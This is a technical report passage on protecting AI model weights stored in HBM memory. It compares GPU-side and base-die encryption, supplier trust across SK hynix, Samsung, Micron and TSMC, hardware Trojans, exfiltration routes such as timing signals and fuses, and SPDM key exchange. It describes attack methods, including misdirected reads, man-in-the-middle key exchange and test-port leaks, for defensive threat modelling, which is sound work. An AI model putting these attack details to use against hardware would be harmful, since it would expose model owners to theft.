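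This kind of inspection conflicts with good key management, though. A GPU that protects weights should never release its key and should create a new one each time it starts. To allow later inspection, it would have to keep old keys or send them somewhere safe. Using a separate key for each memory region and time period would at least let the developer reveal a small sample without exposing the rest of the model.

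The other option is to give the chiplet the key while the accelerator is running. Spot checks would then work, but each chiplet could read everything in its stack. Model owners who encrypt on the GPU trust it more than the memory, while inspectors who want a guarantee chiplet trust the chiplet more than the GPU. Sharing the key therefore satisfies the inspectors only if the owner will trust the chiplet too. Open-source designs and physical inspection of random samples, both of which Petrie and Aarne recommend, would help establish that trust.

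Confidential computing already causes a similar conflict. Petrie and Aarne consider adding a separate device that reads HBM through the GPU, but note that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks third-party devices from doing this.

They also consider running the checks on the small management processors that GPUs already contain. These processors can access the GPU's internal state and could check the work in plaintext while the HBM held only ciphertext. This would fit well with GPU-side encryption, but the inspectors would have to trust the GPU's designer, and Petrie's chiplet was meant to avoid that.

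Custom HBM also creates a compatibility problem for the chiplet. Petrie counts on the HBM standard to make one design work with many accelerators, but NVHBM replaces the standard interface with a private one. Designers of an independent chiplet would need NVIDIA's cooperation to interpret the traffic on that link. The problem would be smaller if custom HBM used an open standard such as UCIe, a general die-to-die interface that Alphawave Semi suggests for this purpose.

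## What it would mean to trust SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. If the base die handles plaintext weights, the model's owner has to trust whichever of them supplied the stack. Other companies work on the stack before it reaches a data centre, and each can interfere with it in different ways. For example, a designer can hide a circuit in the base die. The company that mounts the finished stack can swap it or tap the wires next to it, but can't easily change what is inside.

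### Who does each step

Preparing a stack takes up to eight steps. Someone specifies what the base die must do, and engineers design its circuits to match. A factory makes masks that carry the circuit pattern and uses them to make wafers. A memory maker produces the DRAM dies, then stacks and tests all the dies. A base die with cryptography would also need someone to load an identity or key into it and someone to sign its firmware. Finally, a packaging company mounts the stack beside the GPU.

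In HBM4, the main difference between the three memory makers is who manufactures the base die. SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E but now buys them from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that also makes NVIDIA's GPUs. These dies are made on a 12-nanometre-class process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). SK hynix itself advertises a base die in TSMC's "advanced logic". Samsung makes its base dies in its own foundry on a 4-nanometre logic process (Samsung, 2026). Micron designs and manufactures both the base die and the DRAM dies in-house, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

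Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4, HBM4E* reports instead that all three companies worked with TSMC to produce HBM4 base dies. For Samsung and Micron, the companies' own statements are more reliable.

The arrangements change with HBM4E. TSMC will make Micron's standard and customised base dies, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). SK hynix reportedly plans to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for most of its HBM4E base dies, according to TrendForce. It may also have Intel make some of them, partly because a TSMC base die could already cost three or four times as much as one of SK hynix's own DRAM dies. SK hynix has not confirmed the Intel plan and told Korean media that "some of the reports are not true".

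The most specific account of who will make NVHBM's base dies is unconfirmed. Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on a Korean newspaper's report, says that NVIDIA asked all three memory makers to use TSMC for the base dies. Samsung reportedly agreed and will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, but is considering its own foundry as a backup if TSMC runs short of capacity. *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (郑, 2026) reports that Samsung declined to comment when the Chinese business outlet Yicai asked about this.

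Counterpoint Research had written in September that the three memory makers would manufacture the NVHBM base die themselves. The two accounts are compatible if the memory makers supply the die and TSMC makes it for them.

Chip designers are also taking on some of the design work. A TrendForce analyst told Yicai that memory makers design standard base dies themselves but will develop custom ones with chip designers. NVIDIA's NVHBM design covers the controller, the interface and the link protocol, according to Counterpoint Research. The memory makers still have to connect that design to their own DRAM and check that it works. A researcher at the Korean university KAIST, quoted in *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'* (박, 2026), says that memory makers still lead most of this work and that customers mainly make requests.

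A single stack may therefore travel between companies more than once. *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2* (陳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, describes the route for SK hynix's version of NVHBM. TSMC makes the base-die wafers and sends them to SK hynix, which stacks the DRAM dies on them, tests the result and returns it to TSMC for mounting.

| Step | SK hynix HBM4 | Samsung HBM4 | Micron HBM4 | NVHBM |
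|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the base die | JEDEC standard, SK hynix and customers | JEDEC standard, Samsung and customers | JEDEC standard, Micron and customers | NVIDIA |
| Design the base die | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | NVIDIA, with the memory makers |
| Make its masks and wafers | TSMC, 12 nm class | Samsung, 4 nm | Micron, in-house process | TSMC, 3 nm at least for Samsung (unconfirmed) |
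| Make the DRAM dies | SK hynix, 1b process | Samsung, 1c process | Micron, 1-beta process | Memory maker, sixth-generation process (unconfirmed) |
| Stack and test | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | Memory maker |
| Load identities or keys | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Sign base-die firmware | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Mount beside an NVIDIA GPU | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC, if NVIDIA keeps its current process |

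The two "not public" rows would matter far more for a base die that encrypts than for today's HBM, which needs no secret key to store data. A memory maker could generate the die's identity key during testing, or NVIDIA could load it after the stack arrives. If NVIDIA loaded the key, fewer people at the memory maker would have access to it.

### What each party could read

Suppose one of these parties is hostile, or a foreign intelligence service has recruited people inside it. Suppose also that everyone else does their job honestly and the cryptography has no flaw. The table shows the most useful form of the weights that the party could reach under each design.

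| Hostile party | GPU-side encryption | Link encryption | Base-die storage encryption | Link plus storage encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-die designer or foundry | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| DRAM-die maker | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Company that stacks and tests | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Plaintext, through a false base die or a test port | Plaintext, if a test port reaches decrypted data |
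| Loader of base-die identities or keys | Ciphertext | Plaintext, if it helps a false base die pass as genuine | Plaintext, if it keeps a permanent storage key and gets the stored ciphertext | Plaintext, if it helps a false base die pass as genuine |
| Signer of base-die firmware | Ciphertext | Plaintext, if firmware can reach the data or key | Plaintext, if firmware can reach the data or key | Plaintext, if firmware can reach the data or key |
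| Company that makes the interposer or mounts the stack | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Plaintext | Ciphertext |

Whoever writes the specification never handles the weights but can make someone else's attack easier. The specification might allow a weak random-number generator or require a diagnostic mode that bypasses the encryption engine. If the GPU did the encryption, neither weakness in the base die would reveal the weights.

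A single memory maker often appears in several rows. Samsung designs and makes the HBM4 base die, makes the DRAM dies, and stacks and tests them. If Samsung were hostile, dividing the keys between the base die and the DRAM dies wouldn't help, because Samsung makes both. Link plus storage encryption protects against a rogue DRAM factory only if the people who control the base die are honest.

GPU-side encryption prevents the memory makers from reading the weights, but they could still alter stored data or make it unavailable.

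### What they could still alter or block

Any party that can place a circuit on the data's route could corrupt the data. Whether the GPU notices depends on where the authentication tags begin and end:

- With GPU-side encryption and tags, the GPU detects changes anywhere in the stack or on the link, except replays of old data.
- With link encryption and tags, it detects changes on the interposer but not in the base die or the DRAM dies.
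- With base-die storage encryption and tags, the base die detects changes in the DRAM dies, but the GPU can't detect changes by the base die or on the interposer.
- With link plus storage encryption and tags on both parts, only changes by the base die itself go unnoticed.

A hostile base die that has the plaintext could also find a particular layer and adjust a few weights so that the model behaves differently on certain inputs. Under GPU-side encryption, the base die has access to the addresses but not the plaintext values, so its changes are much more likely to break the model than to give it a chosen new behaviour.

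Encryption can't ensure that a stack returns data. A hidden circuit could disable the stack on a certain date or after a certain number of reads. When a GPU spreads a model over eight stacks, the model stops if any one of them fails. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs contains 576 stacks, assuming eight per GPU, and a supplier's fault or sabotage could affect many of them at once. The operator couldn't simply replace the stacks, because TSMC has already bonded them into the packages.

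GPU-side encryption makes one kind of sabotage harder to trigger. A hidden circuit in the memory often stays inactive until it receives a signal, such as a rare 64-bit value in the data. If the GPU encrypts data before writing it to memory, an outsider who can send data to the GPU has no practical way to make that value appear in the ciphertext. A rare sequence of addresses or a timer could still trigger the circuit.

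### How a malicious stack could get secrets out

An HBM stack has no network connection of its own, so even if a circuit in the base die could read every weight, an attacker would still need a way to collect them. The possible routes differ greatly in how much data they could carry.

Of the ways data could leave the memory, the base die's direct-access test ports could carry the most, and testing through them may continue after delivery. Semiconductor Engineering asks whether customers of custom HBM will be able to run full tests in the field during scheduled downtime. If they can, a technician may connect equipment or run diagnostic software supplied by the memory maker on a machine that has recently held a model. If the GPU encrypted the data, a port that reads the memory cells would return only ciphertext.

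Other tests run inside the stack. Micron (2025) says its HBM4 has a built-in memory self-test. Such a circuit can read and write the cells without the GPU's compute units, so a designer would have to make sure it reports only whether a test passed, not the contents of memory.

A memory stack could also leak data that it retains after leaving the data centre, but this route could carry less data. The DRAM cells will no longer hold the weights by then. However, memory chips also contain small one-time fuses, which normally record which faulty rows the chip has replaced. A malicious base die could burn a secret into spare fuses, and someone who later recovered the chip could read it. A 256-bit key would need only 256 fuses, but the weights in a 36-gigabyte stack would need 288 billion.

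An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext could recover the weights by stealing only the key, so keys in the base die are a useful target even when the weights are too large to exfiltrate. A stolen session key would not decrypt recordings of later sessions. A stolen permanent identity key would let the attacker build a counterfeit base die that the GPU accepts.

A memory maker could physically recover a stack without stealing it, because operators return failed accelerators for repair and the memory maker may receive the stack to find out what went wrong. A malicious circuit could cause a failure so that the stack goes back to the factory. An operator can prevent this by destroying failed accelerators that have held valuable models, but it would lose the warranty and make it harder for the supplier to find real faults.

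The largest risk may be that a malicious base die leaks data through the GPU. Suppose two customers share a GPU, and one of them works with the attacker. That customer's program reads address A, which belongs to it, so the GPU's access control permits the read. The base die recognises the request but returns the data at address B, where the other customer's weights are stored. The program can then send the weights over its own network connection.

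This attack works against the three designs in which the base die handles plaintext, because the base die can return the victim's data in the form the GPU expects. Link encryption wouldn't stop it, since the base die would correctly encrypt whatever data it sent, including the wrong data. With GPU-side encryption, the GPU would decrypt the block from B as if it came from A, and the result would be meaningless if the encryption depends on the address. A separate key for each customer would add further protection.

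A laboratory that runs only its own approved programs is less exposed to this route, because the attacker has no program on the GPU. The base die could instead send a signal by changing how long reads take, and someone might detect the changes in the model's response times. This is difficult with standard HBM because its reply times are fixed, but a controller in the base die, as in NVHBM, could vary them.

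The signal would be slow. At an illustrative rate of one bit per second, sending 36 gigabytes would take about 9,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. This suggests that timing signals are a serious problem for keys in the base die but not for the weights. Physical limits on outgoing traffic, which the SL5 draft requires, can likewise stop a model from leaving but not something as small as a key.

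### How well inspection finds hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan is a hidden circuit added to a chip for a malicious purpose. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install back doors "that bypass all other security mechanisms." Public research suggests that such circuits can be small.

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a processor containing a Trojan that needed as little as one added logic gate. Its trigger was a capacitor that collected a little charge each time a nearby wire switched. A particular program could make the wire switch often enough to charge the capacitor and trigger the Trojan, which then gave the program privileges it should not have had. Ordinary tests would probably miss the Trojan because ordinary use is unlikely to trigger it.

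A manufacturer can insert a hardware Trojan without adding wires or transistors. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this by changing the electrical type of small regions of silicon inside existing transistors. Applied to the design of an Intel random-number generator, this method made the output much easier to guess without changing the visible layout. An encryption engine in a base die would need a similar generator to make its keys.

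Comparing a finished chip with its design files works better against Trojans that do change the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). One team made 40 small changes to the design files to stand in for Trojans. The other photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for differences. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The comparison also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the building blocks of a digital circuit.

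These results are encouraging for HBM4's 12-nanometre-class and 4-nanometre base dies, but they don't show that the method would work as well there, because the features are smaller than any the team examined. Features at 3 nanometres are smaller still. The method also can't detect a Trojan that a malicious designer put in the design files, because the chip would match them.

Looking at the circuits means taking the chip apart, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If someone altered the masks, every base die from those masks would have the Trojan, and one sufficiently careful examination could reveal it. If someone altered only 1 percent of the stacks, the buyer would need to examine 299 random stacks for a 95 percent chance of including a bad one:

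1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.95

If an attacker altered one stack out of 80,000, the number needed for 10,000 GPUs, an inspector who examined 299 of them would have less than a 0.4 percent chance of picking the altered one. The attacker would have to direct that stack to the right customer, but a top-priority state operation might be able to arrange this.

Commercial laboratories already take HBM apart for other reasons. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* covers a Micron stack from the interposer connection through twelve DRAM dies to the base die. It reports the spacing of connections, the density of TSVs and the materials that hold the dies together. This kind of analysis could expose an extra die or a crude change to the packaging, but it doesn't check every circuit against the design.

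### What the insider cases show

Memory makers have a problem with insiders who steal technology. In February 2025, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM manufacturing technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. That May, prosecutors in Seoul indicted a former SK hynix employee who allegedly took about 11,000 photographs of technical material while planning a move to a Huawei subsidiary. Some of the material concerned a bonding method relevant to HBM.

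That December, the same prosecutors' office indicted ten people over another alleged transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. According to the prosecutors, one former researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Handwritten notes leave no record in the systems companies use to track printing and file transfers.

All these cases concern copying information to help a competitor make memory, and none of the accused faced charges of altering a chip. Sabotage would be harder than theft, which requires access to documents. A saboteur would have to change a design, mask or die without harming its normal operation, and then get the change past engineers who are looking for unexpected behaviour.

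The cases are still relevant to the SL5 threat model because they show that people with deep access to DRAM manufacturing can be willing to break the law for an outside organisation. Stolen base-die designs could also help a state laboratory plan a Trojan, find an undocumented test mode or work out where to probe. The cases are therefore good evidence that memory makers can't rule out infiltration, but weak evidence about how often it leads to sabotage.

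### What would reduce the trust required

A customer can replace the memory maker's base-die logic with its own. For an encrypting base die this is probably the most useful change, because the customer can then inspect the source code and decide where the plaintext and keys go. But the memory maker still receives the finished base dies and tests the stack.

Custom logic can also move testing work to the customer. Semiconductor Engineering's article, written from the viewpoint of the design-software company Synopsys, says that customers would become responsible for finding faulty DRAM cells after stacking, and that conventional test machines can't handle the number and density of the connections. Customers may therefore need a powerful test circuit inside the base die and may have to run test procedures that the memory maker recommends. The circuit and the procedures deserve the same review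 as the encryption engine.

An audit of test access would begin with a complete list of the ports and internal test modes. For each one, the auditor would determine what it can read, which side of any encryption engine it is on, and whether it connects to a contact outside the package. The manufacturer could permanently disable the most powerful modes after final testing. This would make later faults harder to diagnose, so the customer might instead allow these modes only after the base die has erased its keys and memory.

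The KAIST researcher advises memory makers to clearly separate the parts of the base die that contain the customer's circuits from the parts that the memory maker designs. The reason is commercial, since memory makers risk becoming mere suppliers of DRAM dies, but a clear boundary would also give a security reviewer a definite set of wires to check.

### Why several suppliers help less than they seem to

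Buying from all three memory makers protects the supply of stacks, because if one company's products fail, the operator can order more GPUs with the others' memory. It helps less with secrecy. When the base die handles plaintext, each supplier could read whatever its own stacks hold, so each additional supplier is another company that could leak data.

An owner could limit the damage by mixing suppliers within one GPU, so that a dishonest supplier would see only part of each model. This would still expose those parts, and a failure at any supplier could stop the GPU. Differences in speed and heat between the stacks would also make the package harder to build.

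HBM4 also makes it harder to switch suppliers. An SK hynix executive told Reuters that base dies are now customer-specific, so a buyer can no longer easily replace one company's product with a nearly identical one from another (Yang and Lee, 2025, *SK Hynix says readying HBM4 production as it seeks to retain lead*). NVIDIA plans to reverse this with NVHBM, a single standard implementation that several memory makers will offer.

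That standard would make it easier to change the company that makes the DRAM dies, but all three suppliers would share one design for the base die, whose logic handles plaintext. A flaw in NVIDIA's controller would affect every supplier's NVHBM stacks. If the reports about TSMC are correct, the same foundry would also make all the base dies.

### The SL5 draft's supplier controls

Thiergart and colleagues take most of their supplier rules from existing US government guidance. Under these rules, buyers should have several sources for critical components where feasible, and use other protections where the market is too small. The HBM market, with three main suppliers, is close to being too small. The draft also allows for custom development when the risk from a component is unacceptable. An AI company could realistically commission a custom base die, but not its own DRAM factory.

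The draft requires main contractors to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors, with checks that extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. This rule is especially relevant to HBM because an AI laboratory usually doesn't buy it directly. The laboratory buys servers or GPUs, NVIDIA buys the stacks, and SK hynix buys the base dies from TSMC. Without such a rule, the security requirements in a laboratory's contract with NVIDIA might not apply to the people who design, stack or test the memory.

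The draft also calls for screening of people with access to hardware development environments. This would have to extend beyond the factories, because SK hynix has a base-die design team in San Jose, California, that works directly with large US customers, according to TrendForce. When a base die is customised, engineers from several companies work on the same design, which gives the customer more oversight but also means an intelligence service has more people to recruit.

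Chip providers must use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and integration, and buyers must inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. The suggested inspection methods are X-ray or similar imaging, materials analysis and electrical tests. These could find a substituted die or an added component but would probably miss a one-gate Trojan. X-raying a finished GPU can't confirm every transistor in a base die beneath twelve DRAM dies.

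Buyers must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host can't read the accelerator's memory, that attestation gives valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would pass all three tests, so passing them is not evidence that a base die is free of hidden circuits. The tests are still worthwhile because misconfigured or missing protections are probably more common than Trojans.

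The draft suggests lists of approved manufacturers and mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, but notes that private companies can use it only when contracting for the government. Even if a company had access and used a trusted factory for the base die, the memory makers would still produce and stack the DRAM.

### The trust that GPU-side encryption still needs

Moving the encryption to the GPU makes most of these controls less important for secrecy, because the memory makers never receive a key. It doesn't remove the need to trust the people who design and manufacture the GPU. NVIDIA could put a weakness in the encryption engine, and TSMC or someone inside it could alter the GPU's masks. Either could also leak plaintext from the compute units without touching the encryption.

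An encrypting base die would require the owner to trust one more company, whose role would depend on the supplier. With SK hynix's HBM4, TSMC makes both the base die and the GPU, so base-die encryption would add SK hynix as designer, assembler and tester. Samsung's HBM4 would add Samsung in those three roles and as the base-die foundry, and Micron's would add Micron in the same four roles. With NVHBM, the owner would already trust the main designer and probably the foundry, and the new party would be the memory maker that handles the finished base die.

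This makes NVHBM a better place for encryption than a base die from an unfamiliar designer and foundry. But the base die still adds risk, even with TSMC on both lists, because it has its own masks, design files and test modes, and different people work on it. Each gives an attacker another opportunity that GPU-side encryption would avoid.

An attacker with enough control over TSMC to alter the GPU could defeat all four designs. The GPU has to decrypt the weights to use them, so no arrangement of keys between the GPU and its memory can protect them from an altered GPU.

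## How the GPU and the base die would share keys

GPU-side encryption needs a key in only one die, but link encryption, alone or combined with storage encryption, needs the same secret in two dies that different companies may have made. Someone has to put the secret in both dies without letting anyone else copy it.

### A key that never leaves its die

With GPU-side encryption, a hardware random-number generator on the GPU makes a new key at every start-up. AES-256 needs 256 random bits, or 512 in XTS mode, which uses two keys. The GPU loads the bits into registers that only the encryption engine can read. The key disappears when the power goes off, so nobody can decrypt any ciphertext left in the DRAM cells.

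Server CPUs already do something similar. In the systems Gu and colleagues describe, each protected virtual machine has its own temporary memory key. A temporary key doesn't have to be loaded at the factory, and an operator who suspects a leak can restart the GPU and reload the weights. Replacing a memory stack doesn't affect the key, because the stack never had one.

The scheme depends on the random-number generator, since an attacker who can predict its output can guess the key. The GPU should test the generator each time it starts and refuse protected work if the test fails. Such tests detect broken generators well but can miss a cleverly sabotaged one.

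The base die can make its own storage key, B, in the same way. The link key, L, is harder because both dies need it.

### A key written into both dies at assembly

The simplest method is for a machine in the packaging factory to pick a random key and burn it into one-time fuses in both dies. At each startup, the dies exchange fresh random numbers and mix them with this key to get a session key. This needs only symmetric cryptography, so the circuits can be small.

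DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computer hardware, includes this option in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM lets two components identify each other and agree on keys. The specification recommends that a key shared in advance have at least 256 bits.

The packaging company's machine handles every fused key, so one dishonest employee could copy them all. Someone with the copied keys could also decrypt old recordings, because the random numbers sent at start-up cross the link unencrypted. Anyone who recorded those numbers and later obtained the fused key could calculate that session's key.

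If someone swaps a die after the factory burns the fuses, the link won't start because the new die doesn't have the key. A die swapped in before that step receives the key like a genuine one. Revoking a key is difficult because nobody can rewrite a fuse. The designer could include spare keys, but they would be on the same list as the original key. Without spares, the owner has to retire the package.

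Both dies must contribute to the session key. SPDM allows a very simple device to skip its random number, and DMTF acknowledges that an attacker could then replay an earlier start-up. This may be unsafe for memory even if the keys stay secret, although DMTF considers it harmless in that case. If the base die's contents survived the restart, the die would derive the old session key, reset its counter and reuse its old pads, which would leak information about the data. The base die therefore needs a random-number generator or a counter that never resets.

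### A key from a physical unclonable function

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random differences between chips of the same design. One common type uses ordinary on-chip memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip and exists only while the chip has power. Because a few cells change between starts, the factory measures the pattern and stores correction data, a step called enrolment.

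Two dies have different patterns, so PUFs alone can't give them a common key. The factory has to choose the key and store a masked copy in each die. Suppose the GPU's pattern is 1011, the base die's is 0110 and the key is 1100. The factory stores 0111 in the GPU and 1010 in the base die. Each die combines its stored value with its own pattern by exclusive-or, and both get 1100.

The enrolment equipment still has access to the key, so this method requires as much trust in the factory as fuses do. The advantage is that an attacker who takes apart a switched-off chip finds only the masked value. A replacement die has a different pattern and would calculate the wrong key until the factory enrolled it. If the masked values are in rewritable memory, the factory can revoke a key by enrolling both dies again with a new one. But an attacker could also use an enrolment function that still works in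 the field, so a careful designer would probably disable it.

A PUF may be more useful for protecting a private key that the die generates for itself and never has to share.

### Why a key exchange has to prove identity

Two dies can also agree on a new key each time they start, without already sharing a secret. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it. In a small example, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder.

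The GPU picks 6 and sends 8. The base die picks 15 and sends 19. The GPU then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the base die raises 8 to the power of 15. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. A passive tap captures only 8 and 19. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to calculate the key from those values on an ordinary computer.

An active device on the link can defeat the exchange. If it picks 13, which gives the value 21, and sends 21 to both dies in place of the real values, the GPU calculates a key of 18 and the base die calculates a key of 7. The device can calculate both keys, so it decrypts each block with one and encrypts it again with the other. Every authentication tag is valid, so neither die detects the attack.

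That device would have to carry all the traffic on the link. A simpler attack changes only the key exchange. If the device sends both dies the value 1, each calculates a key of 1, and a passive tap can then decrypt the traffic. Good implementations reject such values.

The UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a presentation on the die-to-die standard UCIe, treats this kind of interception as a real threat. It points out that opening a package exposes the wires between dies, and that their usual position in the top metal layers makes such attacks easier. It includes no experiments, but it requires secret keys to be encrypted when they cross between chiplets.

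### The exchange, message by message

To make the exchange safe, each die needs an identity that the other can check. In the factory, the die generates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. At start-up, the GPU and one memory stack could then use SPDM as follows:

1. **Rules.** The GPU asks which versions, features and algorithms the base die supports, and they settle on one set.
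2. **Identity.** The base die sends its certificate and those above it in the chain. The GPU checks the signatures up to a root key that it already has.
3. **Challenge and exchange.** The GPU sends 32 random bytes and a temporary public value. The random bytes are the challenge, because an old answer won't match them.
4. **Answer.** The base die returns its own random bytes and temporary public value, with a hash of its firmware if the GPU asked for one. It signs the whole conversation so far and adds a code calculated from the new shared secret.
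5. **Confirmation.** The GPU returns a code of its own, which proves that it calculated the same secret. If the base die wants proof of the GPU's identity, the GPU also sends its certificate and a signature.
6. **Start.** The base die confirms, and encrypted traffic can begin.

SPDM also has a separate challenge message, but the signature in the fourth step does the same job.

The device in the middle now fails because the base die's signature doesn't match the GPU's record. The base die signs that it received 21 and sent 19, whereas the GPU sent 8 and received 21. The device can't produce a matching signature without the base die's private key.

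The base die should also require the GPU's signature. Otherwise, anyone who powered up a stolen stack could open a session with it.

SPDM derives two secrets from the shared secret, one for data going from the GPU to the base die and one for data coming back. Separate keys matter because both dies start counting at zero, so with a single key the first write and the first read would use the same pad. A GPU with eight stacks would hold eight sessions and 16 data keys. Giving each of the 256 channels its own pair would take 512 keys. SPDM provides an extra secret for deriving them but leaves the method to the designer.

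NVIDIA's H100 already shares keys with its host on a smaller scale. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver and the GPU use SPDM to agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys. The eight engines that copy data use 32 of these. Each engine has four, because it needs separate keys for each direction and for ordinary and privileged software.

The H100 also shows that strong keys protect only what the designer encrypts or authenticates with them. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of some commands were encrypted but the pointers to them were not, so a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands. The equivalent mistake on an HBM link would be to protect the data but let an attacker change the commands.

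### Who sees the secret, and what happens when it leaks

With certificates, the session keys stay inside the two dies. If each die generates its own private identity key, the factory doesn't need access to it. The company that signs the certificates handles only public keys, but it could certify a fake die.

Recordings of old traffic are also safer than with a fused key. Both dies delete their temporary secrets after the exchange, so an attacker who later extracts an identity key can impersonate that die but can't decrypt earlier sessions. However, both dies need a good random-number generator. If an attacker can predict the base die's temporary secret, they can calculate the session key even if the GPU's secret is unpredictable.

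A plain certificate check would accept any genuine stack, including a swapped-in one, and anyone who extracted the private key from one scrapped stack could impersonate a stack in any GPU. Pairing the dies during assembly solves both problems. The factory could store a fingerprint of each stack's public key in the GPU, which would take 2,048 fuses for eight stacks at 256 bits each. SPDM supports a similar arrangement in which one side has the other's public key in advance and needs no certificate.

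Pairing by public key is probably the best of these methods for a package whose dies never change. The packaging company handles no secrets, and a die swapped in later fails the check. The company could still pair the GPU with a fake die initially, so the GPU should check the certificate as well as the fingerprint.

To revoke an identity, the manufacturer has to tell everyone who might still accept it. A GPU starting up has no internet connection of its own, so it needs either a signed revocation list in its firmware or an outside system to check for it. The H100 relies on software in the customer's virtual machine, which checks with an NVIDIA service whether each certificate is still valid.

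Revoking one bonded stack means retiring the whole GPU, but firmware flaws are easier to deal with. The H100 derives the key that signs its reports from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key. If a base die did the same, the manufacturer could issue corrected firmware and verifiers could reject the old version while the hardware stayed in service. New firmware wouldn't help if an attacker had extracted the fused secret.

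### Where the messages would travel

The GPU and the base die also need a channel to exchange messages before they have a key. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between processors and devices such as GPUs, uses a small mailbox in the device. According to the design-software company Cadence, PCIe's link encryption, called IDE, begins with the two ends establishing their identities, usually through SPDM. They then set up the link keys with a second protocol, IDE_KM, configure the connection and start encrypting.

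CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM* describes how IDE_KM messages travel as ordinary data inside an SPDM session and deliver 256-bit keys to the link hardware. Williams's 2025 Linux kernel patch, *PCI/IDE: Add IDE establishment helpers*, separates loading the keys from setting up the stream in the two ports.

The same division would suit HBM. A small security processor on each die could run the slow exchange and pass the keys to AES engines that never process certificates. A base-die designer could build on Caliptra, an open-source design for a chip's security core that CHIPS Alliance documents.

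UCIe provides a channel for sharing keys but apparently does not provide the keys themselves. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) describes a management network on separate sideband wires that carry 800 megabits per second. A lead chiplet can use this network to load firmware into the others. The new features do not include link encryption or key exchange. However, the consortium's 2023 presentation calls for a full root of trust in the lead die and a smaller one in every chiplet, which would manage local keys and enforce the policies it receives.

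That presentation also rules out management protocols so complex that every chiplet needs a processor. Public-key signatures are hard to reconcile with this goal, and a key shared in advance would be more practical for a very small chiplet. But a custom HBM base die with room for a memory controller should also have room for a small processor.

JEDEC's announcement of the HBM4 standard mentions no identity keys, authentication or key channel, and JEDEC would probably have advertised such a large addition. HBM stacks do have a device ID with a serial number, which a host can read through a test port. But the serial number doesn't prove that a stack is genuine, because a counterfeit can return a copied one. It is safest to assume that a designer would have to add everything described here to a custom base die.

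### How long a counter lasts

The dies must change the link key before a transfer counter runs out and starts again. At 2 TB/s and 64 bytes per transfer, a stack makes

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 64 = 31.25 billion transfers per second.

A 32-bit counter has about 4.29 billion values, so it would last 0.14 seconds. The table compares wider counters and shows the effect of giving each of the 32 channels its own counter.

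| Counter width | One counter for the stack | One counter per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.14 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 2.5 hours | 3.3 days |
| 56 bits | 27 days | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 19 years | 600 years |

With a single 32-bit counter, each stack would need about 630,000 key changes a day, and a late change would either stop the memory or reuse a pad. A 64-bit counter avoids this without taking up space on the link. Even at the 5.3 TB/s that NVHBM might reach, it would take seven years to run out. It also fits into the 96-bit input that AES-GCM usually takes, leaving 32 bits to identify the channel.

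Even with a 64-bit counter, one key should not be used for years. Under a single key, AES in counter mode never produces the same 16-byte pad twice, whereas random pads would occasionally repeat. With enough ciphertext, an attacker could use the missing repeats to learn a little about the data. The usual upper limit on the attacker's advantage after n blocks is n<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>129</sup>. At 2 TB/s, that limit is about 1 in 3 billion after an hour but 1 in 44 after a year. Changing the key every hour would keep the risk negligible.

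Storage keys reach their usage limit far more slowly than link keys because only writes count toward it. Filling all 288 gigabytes of a Rubin GPU's memory takes 18 billion AES blocks, and the link to one stack would encrypt that many in about a seventh of a second. Reading the weights again doesn't add to a storage key's count, since the memory cells return the same ciphertext.

### Changing keys and surviving resets

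SPDM can replace a link key without repeating the whole exchange. One side requests an update, and both calculate the new secret from the old one with a one-way function. After the other side acknowledges the request, the first side sends a test message under the new key. Once the test succeeds, both sides can delete the old key.

Someone who steals a new key can't calculate the earlier ones, but can calculate all the later ones the same way the dies do. Only a full exchange with fresh random numbers prevents the thief from calculating the next key. A sensible policy might be to update the key every hour and run a full exchange whenever the operator loads a model.

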